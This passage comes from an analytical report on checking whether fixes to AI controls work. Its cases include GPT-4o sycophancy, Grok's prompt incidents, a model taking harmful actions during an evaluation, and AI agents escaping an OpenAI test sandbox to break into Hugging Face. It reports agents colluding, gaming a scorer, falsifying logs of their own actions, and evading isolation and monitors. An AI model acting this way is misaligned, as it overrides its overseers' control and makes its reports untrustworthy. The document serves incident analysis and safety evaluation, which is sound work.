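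Three months later, Amazon's retail site had several outages. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites an internal note, obtained by CNBC, that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one outage involved such tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, a person already decided whether to act on the agent's advice but lacked the information to see that it was wrong, and a second approver who trusted the same wiki would probably have made the same mistake.

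### A checkpoint before release

A human checkpoint can fail without approval fatigue. Before April 2025, OpenAI had made only a handful of major updates to GPT-4o in almost a year, so the approvers weren't facing hundreds of requests a day, but they still approved the update that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

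OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the new version with the old by giving it to a small share of users, those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and launched because of the positive signals from users.

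In the checkpoint tree, this is mostly H3, because the people deciding had a warning and approved anyway. H2 contributed, because measuring sycophancy would have replaced a vague impression with a specific finding.

Users' preference for agreeable answers may also have been a common cause, contributing to both the model's sycophancy and its good A/B test results. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests also use such ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If so, the testers were a more independent check than the A/B tests, but OpenAI gave the A/B tests more weight.

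The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Those changes address the model's behaviour, and the new launch rules address the checkpoint. As OpenAI announced them in May 2025, the rules require the following:

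- Somebody must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, weighing both measurements and testers' impressions.
- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality count as reasons to block a launch, as other safety risks already did.
- OpenAI commits to blocking a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.
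- The launch process includes evaluations of sycophancy.

OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish the known limitations of each update.

The sycophancy evaluations are the most concrete of these changes, and they repair H2 for this one fault. The commitment to act on impressions is broader, because it could stop a launch over a problem that nobody can measure yet. But the announced rules don't give the testers a veto, and they don't specify how strong or how widely shared a doubt must be to block a launch. Experienced testers will probably find something slightly off in most new models, so the people deciding could follow the new rules and still make the same choice as in April.

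## Checking that a control change worked

OpenAI could follow all of its new launch rules and still release another sycophantic model, so announcing the rules doesn't show that they work. "The fix worked" can mean four different things, and each needs its own test. The table applies the four tests to the better filter in the running example, which should miss one destructive command in 50 instead of one in 10.

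| Claim | Test | For the better filter |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in place | configuration audit | every agent's commands pass through the new version |
| It blocks the recorded incident | replay | it stops the command that deleted the database |
| It lowers the rate of such incidents | varied and adversarial tests | it misses at most 2% of destructive commands it has never seen |
| It creates no new harm | live monitoring | harmless work continues and engineers don't bypass the filter |

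None of these claims follows from the one above it. A filter could block the recorded command but miss every variation on it. It could also catch nearly everything but annoy engineers so much that they run their agents without it.

A configuration audit compares the announced change with what the live system runs. For the filter, the auditor lists every route by which an agent can send commands to the database and confirms that the new version covers each one. Sending a harmless command that only the new filter should block, from each agent's own environment, gives stronger evidence than an entry in the code repository, which shows only that somebody wrote the change. The audit also has to cover how people use the control, because a check that users can switch off, such as Claude Code's permission prompts, can be missing from much of a product's use.

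### Replay as a regression test

Replaying a recorded incident can help engineers find its cause. After the repair, the same recording can become a regression test, which they rerun after every later change to check that the fault hasn't returned. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that builds such a test from a recorded incident and one assertion, such as "the system refused the delete command".

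The tool has two modes. In full replay, the model's outputs come from the recording, so the test runs without a model and gives the same result every time. In cut-point replay, some steps come from the recording and others run live. In one example, a trading agent's first decision came from the recording, while the order tool and the agent's next decision ran live.

In the database example, full replay would show whether the new filter blocks the original command. Cut-point replay would also show what the agent does next, which matters because it may try another command. Full replay can't test a new instruction in the agent's prompt, because the model generated its recorded outputs without that instruction.

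A regression test must also be able to fail. In *Chronicle*, which uses six recorded incidents, a good test must fail the code without the guard, pass the code with it, and pass a harmless case. The researchers also deliberately break the guarded tools and count how many broken versions each test detects. All six agents run against simulated services with fixed behaviour, so the benchmark is better evidence about guards written in code than about how a real model's behaviour varies.

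According to *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing companies' agents, replaying recorded tool responses in a fixed order fails as soon as an agent makes two harmless lookups in a different order. Matching each response to the details of the request solves that problem, but testers still need a simulator when the agent makes a request that isn't in the recording. Simulators and automatic graders can miss the same problems, so the method requires a "production canary", a limited live release, to confirm any improvement.

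Because agents vary between runs, *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes testing whether an agent passes with sufficient probability. In the invented replays of the database incident, the agent still issued the destructive command 6% of the time after the repair, which made the tool output name the database. If the company had tested that repair in only 20 replays, it would have had a 29% chance (0.94²⁰) of seeing no destructive command, and might have announced that the problem was solved. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends fixing the random seed when re-creating a failure. That helps investigators reproduce one run, but testing the repair requires many different seeds.

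### Why nobody can test the top event directly

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. For 20 clean replays, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 14%, so the harm could still occur in up to one run in seven.

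The better filter should lower the probability of a deletion from 0.00012 to 0.000024 per task. To support a rate below 0.000024, the company would need 3 / 0.000024 = 125,000 tasks without a deletion, or 125 days of normal work. But if the filter performed exactly as predicted, the company would expect three deletions in those 125 days and would have only a 5% chance of seeing none.

Showing that deletions have become rarer than before is easier, but it still takes 25,000 tasks without a deletion, or 25 days. Even if the filter worked as predicted, the company would still have a 45% chance of at least one deletion in that time. A shorter period without deletions is very weak evidence that the change worked. With the old filter, 43% of weeks passed without a deletion, so the company might well have had a first week without one even if it had changed nothing.

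### Testing the branch instead

In the fault tree, the better filter changes only F, the chance that the filter misses a destructive command. The company can therefore estimate F by writing destructive commands itself and running them against a copy of the system, without waiting for an agent to issue them. By the rule of three, about 150 such commands without a miss support a miss rate below 2%.

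That is a strict test. A filter that misses exactly 2% of commands would pass it only 5% of the time, while one that misses 0.2% would pass 74% of the time. If the company wants to know only whether the new filter is better than the old one, it can compare them. The number of commands each filter needs, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

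n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.1 − 0.02)² ≈ 135

The old filter would miss 13 or 14 of its 135 commands and the new one about three.

The company can run either test in an afternoon, but the P(T) it calculates from the miss rate also depends on the tree. The company multiplies the new F by its old estimates for the command, the credential and the reviewer. A test of 150 commands won't show whether reviewers have relaxed because they trust the new filter, or whether the tree lacks a route that avoids the filter.

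The commands should differ in wording, the tool they use and the database they affect. Some should come from a person who knows how the filter works and is trying to get past it. The company should report the results of those commands separately, because they show whether the filter has a gap, not how often an ordinary agent would encounter it.

Past incidents are a good source of test cases. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after unwanted actions during long tasks, and had built adversarial evaluations from the failures. It says that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. According to IT Brief, OpenAI also replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, and the new controls caught far more of the actions. OpenAI considered the missed ones low in severity. This is OpenAI's account of its own repair,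 but unlike most such accounts, it links a test result to later behaviour.

The newsletter thezvi responded that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The worry is reasonable, since engineers can fit a repair so closely to known incidents that it passes every test built from them. One precaution is to hide some incidents from the people designing the repair and use those only for testing.

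### What the sample sizes assume

All these figures are reliable only if the test cases resemble real ones. The rules that Yang tested did far worse on actions involving cloud and identity systems than on other actions, so a clean result on one kind of command may not be evidence of how a rule will do on another.

The trials also have to be independent. If the company writes 15 destructive commands and makes ten small variations of each, it has 150 test cases. But if the filter always treats variations of the same command alike, they count as only 15 trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 18% instead of 2%.

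A test of a change to an agent's instructions or training has to measure what the agent does. Asking the agent what it would do is a poor substitute, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found after Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful actions against uninvolved real people during an AISI evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its work so far, then either resumed the task in a simulation or questioned the model. When questioned, the model often answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it often continued anyway when the task resumed. In some replays, it continued even though the edited summary contained an explicit instruction to stop.

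Testing a control change also assumes that the system won't recognise the test and behave differently as a result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. All 12 could tell the two apart with accuracy well above chance, and in each family of closed models the newest did best.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their behaviour, though the direction varied by model. It also cites work that found small effects or none. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, found that three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their written reasoning mentioned a test, but it found no systematic influence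 on outcomes. One model finished a hazardous task after guessing that the testers wanted it to.

AISI had the same difficulty when it moved from the replays to 100 varied scenarios. Later Anthropic models misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether the models had improved or recognised the test. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, but good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

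An agent may behave differently when it suspects a test, which is a reason to make repairs outside the model where a company has the choice. A fixed rule in the database software works the same way in a test as in live use, so 150 commands without a failure are equally good evidence whether or not the agent suspects a test. A company that retrains the model has to rely more on evidence from live use.

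### Live monitoring and when to withdraw a fix

The company needs to choose a measure and a period before live monitoring starts, since otherwise people can stop counting when the figures look good. Deletions are too rare to be the measure, but the company can count the destructive commands that the filter misses. At a thousand tasks a day, the agents issue about 300 destructive commands in 30 days, of which the old filter would miss 30 and the new one six. Most missed commands do no harm because the agent usually has no production credential, but the company can still find them by searching the log of commands that the filter let through.

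The company could decide to keep the new filter if it misses no more than 12 commands in the first 30 days. A filter that misses 2% would almost certainly pass, and one that still misses 10% would almost certainly fail.

Monitoring also has to look for new harm caused by the change. The better filter wrongly stops about ten tasks a day, so some engineers may run their agents without it. If they bypass it in a share b of tasks, and those tasks are otherwise typical, the overall miss rate is 0.02 × (1 − b) + b. This reaches the old rate of 0.1 when b is about 8%. Above that share, the change has made deletions more likely, unless engineers were already bypassing the old filter.

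The company should withdraw a fix when measurements show that it adds more risk than it removes, or that it has a clear drawback and no detectable benefit. Even a fix that does nothing can do damage if reviewers check less carefully because of it. But the company shouldn't simply go back to the system that failed. It could suspend the agent's production work until it has a replacement fix.

### Grok in May and July 2025

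xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt for the chatbot's remarks about "white genocide" in May 2025. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company explains that the change had circumvented its review of prompt changes. IT-Online quotes the remedies. xAI would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another episode in February.

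On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update the night before had unexpectedly added old instructions to the model's input. Some of these told it that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours.

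These trees are reconstructions from public accounts:

```
May 2025: Grok raises "white genocide" in unrelated answers
└── AND
    ├── E   employee changes the prompt without review
    ├── N   no test catches the effect before release
    ├── M   model follows the instruction
    └── S   nobody stops the answers in time

July 2025: Grok posts antisemitic replies
└── AND
    ├── OR  harmful instructions reach the model
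    │   ├── E   employee changes the prompt without review   no evidence
    │   ├── U   code update adds old instructions            xAI's account
    │   └── V   published edit has unforeseen effects        rival account
    ├── N   no test catches the effect before release
    ├── M   model follows the instructions
    └── S   nobody stops the replies in time
```

The review promised in May addresses E. According to xAI, the July instructions arrived through U. The May tree doesn't include U because it wasn't needed to explain the May incident. In the wider system, E was one input of an OR gate, so closing it left the other inputs open.

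Publishing the prompts didn't help either. The programmer Willison (2026) points out on his weblog that the line about offending people does not appear in the prompt history that xAI had published. xAI was updating that collection by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. A configuration audit in June that compared the published text with what the model received might have shown that the two could differ. Karim and colleagues make the general point that a control on one part of the system doesn't change a failure path that doesn't go through that part.

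The monitoring team should have helped with S, whatever the route. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 but did not disable the bot until that afternoon. Either the team wasn't fully working or it was too slow for a chatbot that posts in public, and outsiders couldn't tell which. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked xAI which of the promised checks and measures it had enacted.

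Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different cause, an edit over the July 4 weekend that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI had published that edit, and Willison at first suspected it too. xAI's own explanation has better support because the company ran experiments to isolate the lines responsible, though outsiders could not easily repeat those experiments. Both accounts lead to a similar verdict on the May review. If the published edit was the cause, anyone could have read the new instruction, but nobody acted on it in time.

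Testing Grok's answers before any change went live would have addressed N, which lies outside the OR gate and so applies to all three routes. M also deserves attention. Willison quotes a commenter, Ian Bicking, who doubts that a small prompt change could push other companies' models so far.

After the July episode, xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and announced more monitoring and pre-release checks. It also ran a replay test, simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. A week later, xAI reported a related problem in its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" during the July episode, and answered with that name. Replaying the July 8 posts could not have revealed this problem, because the meme arose from the incident itself. xAI added an instruction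 not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later had to extend the wording.

### Who should check

The developer has to do most of the testing, because it has the logs, the exact configuration and the means to replay an incident. But it also has an interest in the change passing. A simple safeguard is to have people who didn't design the change run the tests, and to set the passing mark before they start.

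Outside evaluators are most useful for the varied tests. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok separately in its app, on its website and as the @grok account on X, and rated the risk unacceptable. This was a broad review of the product, not a check on the July repair. Testing each access point was still a good choice, because the July fault was in the code for the X account and a test of the app alone would have missed it.

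An outside body can have its own interests. AISI was investigating an incident in its own evaluation, so its conclusions about the model also affect how much blame falls on the test environment. Järviniemi and colleagues shared unredacted transcripts with Anthropic, which published a separate analysis. AISI was also giving METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access for a review.

A regulator can check a control change without rerunning the tests by requiring the developer to name the measure, the period and the threshold in advance, then asking for the results and for proof that the change is in place. Counts of public incidents can't replace these checks. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, 8% of the records about agents that needed approval for their actions involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. This gap doesn't show that human approval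 prevents harm, because the approval group consists almost entirely of vulnerabilities and demonstrations that researchers reported before anyone was hurt.

### Testing again after a model update

A control change that worked with one model version may not work with the next, even if the company changes nothing else. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the rates of harmful action differed sharply between versions from the same developer. Some models mostly stopped because the action was out of scope or harmful, while others mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. A more capable successor to a model that stopped because of obstacles may overcome them, so testers should check why a model passed as well as whether it did.

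The same could happen with the deleted database. A new model might search the workspace more thoroughly, which would raise L (the chance of finding a leftover credential), or write destructive commands in forms new to the filter. The 150 test commands would then no longer resemble real ones. The company should put the new model in the recorded situation, collect the commands it issues, and test the filter on those. Full replay can't replace this step because it never calls the model, so it gives the same result for every version.

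Companies that rent a model may not learn of an update in time, so the configuration audit should record the exact model version. If that version differs from the one tested, the analyst should mark the repair's effect on the incident rate "open" again until somebody has repeated the tests.

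## A full case: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Most of the earlier trees relied on short public records that left several branches open. The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is documented in much more detail. OpenAI released a 37-page report on August 26, and independent researchers published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

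The intrusion began while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified software weakness. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI explains that it ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but from July 8, agents reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

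Most of these agents ran an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. A few ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

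OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn what this meant |
| June 27 | an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
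| July 5 | a second alert, after agents had taken control of a shared internal service | rebuilt the service, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | began stopping ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

By July 19 the attack had been over for six days. Hugging Face had itself cut off the agents' access, and it had disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

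### The tree

The following tree is a reconstruction, mostly from OpenAI's report, which does not contain a fault tree:

```
X   agents from OpenAI's tests break into Hugging Face
└── AND
    ├── P   agents pursue the score by unauthorised means
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── P1  training has reinforced such behaviour
    │       └── P2  some tasks seem to have no permitted solution
    ├── B   agents meant to be isolated can share findings
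    ├── OR  a route leads out of the test environment
    │   ├── R1  weakness that OpenAI knew about by July 5
    │   └── R2  weakness that OpenAI did not know about
    ├── G   no guardrail blocks the agents' actions
    ├── V   Hugging Face's own defences fail
    └── S   nobody stops the tests in time
        └── AND
            ├── S1  monitoring leads to no stop after July 7
            └── S2  earlier warnings lead to no lasting stop
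```

There is good evidence that nearly all of these events occurred. It is often less clear that the intrusion needed them.

| Event | Did it occur? | Did the intrusion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | supported by OpenAI's review of its training runs | inferred |
| P2 | confirmed: OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks | inferred, with strong evidence |
| B | confirmed by OpenAI and the outside researchers | inferred |
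| R1 | ruled out for this attack, since OpenAI had closed it | no |
| R2 | confirmed by OpenAI | yes, because no other route is known |
| G | confirmed by OpenAI | inferred from later tests |
| V | confirmed by Hugging Face | yes |
| S1 | confirmed: the next alert came on July 19 | yes, if a stop would have come before July 11 |
| S2 | confirmed by OpenAI | inferred |

The evidence for P1 comes from OpenAI's search through its old training records. In May, agents in training that could not get a file they needed had already begun looking for unauthorised ways to obtain it. In another training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library copied the original and received a reward. Unauthorised probing also became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the experimental model. This makes P1 a plausible cause, but nobody has repeated the test on the same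 model trained without those rewards.

P2 has better support. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If those figures count distinct tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Hard tasks could still attract discussion without causing the attack, but many agents explicitly reasoned that their own task was impossible.

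The scoring may have made this worse. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or OpenAI caught it cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article. An agent with an impossible task therefore could not lower its score by trying to cheat.

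B and the route out had a common cause. The agents shared findings and reached the internet through the same internal service, which was meant to supply them with software packages. Someone who treated "agents cannot talk to each other" and "agents cannot reach the internet" as two separate barriers would have overestimated the protection. The common cause also meant that one repair could cover both events, and on July 20 OpenAI removed the service from this test environment.

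The repairs of July 5 and 6 failed because R1, the weakness OpenAI closed, was only one input to an OR gate. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents got back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 through another weakness in the rebuilt service. This is the substitution problem from the database example, and here the agents took about a day at most to find a substitute. A repair above the gate, such as removing the service or keeping the tests paused, would have worked whichever weakness the agents found.

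S2 is the hardest event to judge. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than the technical report, which says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A blog post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should" instead of "could". Neither statement establishes that an earlier response would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI responded on July 5 and apparently interrupted the tests for two days, but then restarted them with most of the tree unchanged. To prevent the intrusion, a stop would have had to last until somebody understood what the agents had been doing.

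### What OpenAI planned to change

The plan of action in OpenAI's report reaches most of the tree:

| Part of the plan | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Network and access protections | the route out | narrower scope |
| Confined execution | the route out, and B | narrower scope |
| Automated security testing | the route out | none of the three: it looks for gaps in other controls |
| Alerts about unusual activity | S1 | guardrail that flags, with a human decision |
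| Wider monitoring of models' reasoning | S1 | guardrail that flags, with a human decision |
| Alignment training | P | none of the three: it changes the model |
| Centralised incident response | S1 and S2 | human decisions |

The first two are the strongest because they apply whatever the agents intend. OpenAI says high-risk tests will run inside virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around each sandbox and a separate one around the whole cluster. If the layers are independent, an agent has to defeat both. But they may share weaknesses, as B and the route out did. Any service that agents can still reach from inside is also a possible new input to the OR gate.

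Alignment training is the only part that addresses P. OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which would give an agent with an impossible task an alternative to cheating. It also plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would be simpler, but the next model may be the first to solve some of them, so the test would become less informative.

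The plan includes no commitment to switch the blocking classifiers back on for such tests. Doing so would defeat the purpose of measuring the most a model can do, so G apparently stays partly open by design, and the other branches have to compensate.

The incident-response changes include something close to an oversight checkpoint, since OpenAI intends to define who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. A rule requiring approval for restarts would have applied on July 7, but only if the approver had known about the observations from May.

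For the most severe alerts, responders are now also expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is an improvement because uncertainty now leads to a pause, but it might not have changed the decision of June 27. The responders that day correctly traced the alert to a hacking test, where some suspicious activity is normal. Under the new rule, they could still have called it expected behaviour unless somebody had defined in advance which behaviour was out of bounds. OpenAI says it is developing such definitions.

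Several items under the heading "Changes made" were still unfinished in August. OpenAI was "developing" tools to halt tests across the company and "working on" a way to end them automatically when nobody answers an alert. A configuration audit then would have found only part of the plan in place.

### Would the production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI's report also claims that the company's production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It gives three pieces of evidence, of unequal strength.

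The first concerns the classifiers that stop customers from using OpenAI's models for dangerous hacking. OpenAI says they would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym, which is easy to believe because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. But they would also have flagged an agent doing exactly what the test asked, so they would have prevented the intrusion by blocking the test itself.

The second is an evaluation that OpenAI created after the incident to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. With production instructions and surrounding software, the rate "can drop" to less than 1% of what it is with the lighter instructions used for research models. The report attributes the drop to the Codex set-up in one place and the ChatGPT set-up in another. It does not give the number of runs, the starting rate or the name of the model. OpenAI had stopped all use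 of the main experimental model by July 25, so the results may well come from a different model.

When thousands of agents are running, a hundredfold reduction in the share willing to take part also need not reduce the risk of an intrusion a hundredfold. The outside researchers found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 700 joined the attack. If the total was 20,000, then 3.5% joined, and a hundredth of that rate would still leave about seven agents. Those seven would have had fewer partners and might never have reached Hugging Face, so the risk would certainly have fallen, but it took only one agent to start the main message board.

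The third piece of evidence is the most relevant. In a replay test of the kind described earlier, OpenAI ran Auto-review, the separate agent that approves or denies Codex's actions, on recorded runs ("rollouts") from the incident. OpenAI reports that Auto-review "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout", but calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs it tested or how it chose them. It also gives no false-alarm rate. That rate is important here because a reviewer that flagged every action in a hacking test would have caught all the dangerous ones.

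Even a larger test of this kind would leave several questions open:

- Recorded agents cannot react. A live agent whose action was blocked might have tried something else, and "most" leaves some actions that would have gone through.
- Auto-review examines only actions that need elevated permission. The agents started from a service that they were allowed to use, so it is unclear how many of their early steps would have reached the reviewer.
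- A flag has to stop something. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June, and the runs continued.

The last point also applies to OpenAI's claim about its monitors, which read models' reasoning and actions but did not run on these tests. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this type of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it was tested partly on material used to improve it.

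The outside researchers did not assess any of this. They say in a footnote that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, which is an informed opinion rather than a test result. The evidence makes it likely that production guardrails would have made the intrusion harder, but it does not provide a probability for G.

### What the outside researchers could examine

The independent analysis came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI formally set the period covered as June 26 to July 13, but almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000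 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Agents assigned one another work, and some deliberately risked failing their own task to get information for the group. This supports B as a cause, because Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached the milestones the group reached.

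The most useful finding for the tree is why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. The agents kept going because they believed the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained an answer, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. OpenAI's blog post gives much the same account and adds that none of this improved the agents' score. OpenAI's technical report, however, says that the agents were looking for solutions online.

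This suggests another event under P, "agents wrongly believe that the scorer checks their method". It passes the stopping rule, since the transcripts confirm it and OpenAI could have changed it. But correcting that belief would be a bad repair. If agents had known that nobody checked the method, they could have submitted their illegitimate answers in July and left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have overestimated its model's abilities without noticing. A better repair is to reward honest failure, as OpenAI plans to do.

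The two reports seem to disagree about whether the agents falsified records of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of their transcripts, which showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases they noticed were small and obvious experiments. Perhaps the monitors read a different record from the transcripts the researchers received. If they don't, a guardrail that relies on those records could review the wrong action, which would make G more likely than the replay test suggests.

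The researchers describe several limits of their analysis. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made several errors that they noticed only later, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

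The topics excluded from the researchers' investigation matter more for the choice of repairs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs as out of scope. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims. Their work is therefore independent evidence for P and B. The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for evidence about P1, G, S1 and S2.

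METR had asked for investigations of serious incidents to go further and cover what motives drove the behaviour and how they arose from training (P1), according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms of access extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has. That seems reasonable for the branches that the researchers could not check, though Wijk and colleagues worried that treating companies harshly would discourage them from inviting anyone in at all.

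### Was it mainly a failure of incident response?

Some critics emphasize S most. thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* calls the incident "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure", in addition to the failures in the model and the infrastructure. Its main complaint is that a model with few safeguards ran for days without human monitoring in a sandbox it could escape.

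California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar argument in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after subpoenaing the company in October. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

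The timeline strongly supports the critics. A little over three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data, so a person had plenty of time to act, unlike at PocketOS.

OpenAI's defence is partly that the warnings were hard to classify. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident primarily as a security issue and only later understood it as models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This may explain why responders on July 5 treated a problem with the agents as a server problem, closing the weaknesses they had found without changing the agents' behaviour. But it doesn't fully excuse the mistake, because a team had already seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in May.

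"Culture" is a poor basic event because hardly any record could refute it. A more specific event would be "nobody with authority to keep the tests stopped knew about the May observations". Emails and duty rosters could confirm that, and a company can change it. But supervision alone would be a weak fix, because people would have to react correctly to every alert, while the agents need only one open route.

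### The failure of September 20

On September 20, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan, another agent, running an unidentified research model, escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot, according to California's complaint as summarised by IBTimes UK. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before people intervened.

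According to OpenAI's account in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026), the company stopped the affected run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead linked the pause to earlier incidents from the summer. OpenAI may have had both reasons. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

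The tree helps to separate the parts of the August plan that had worked by then from those that hadn't:

| Branch | In July | On September 20 |
|---|---|---|
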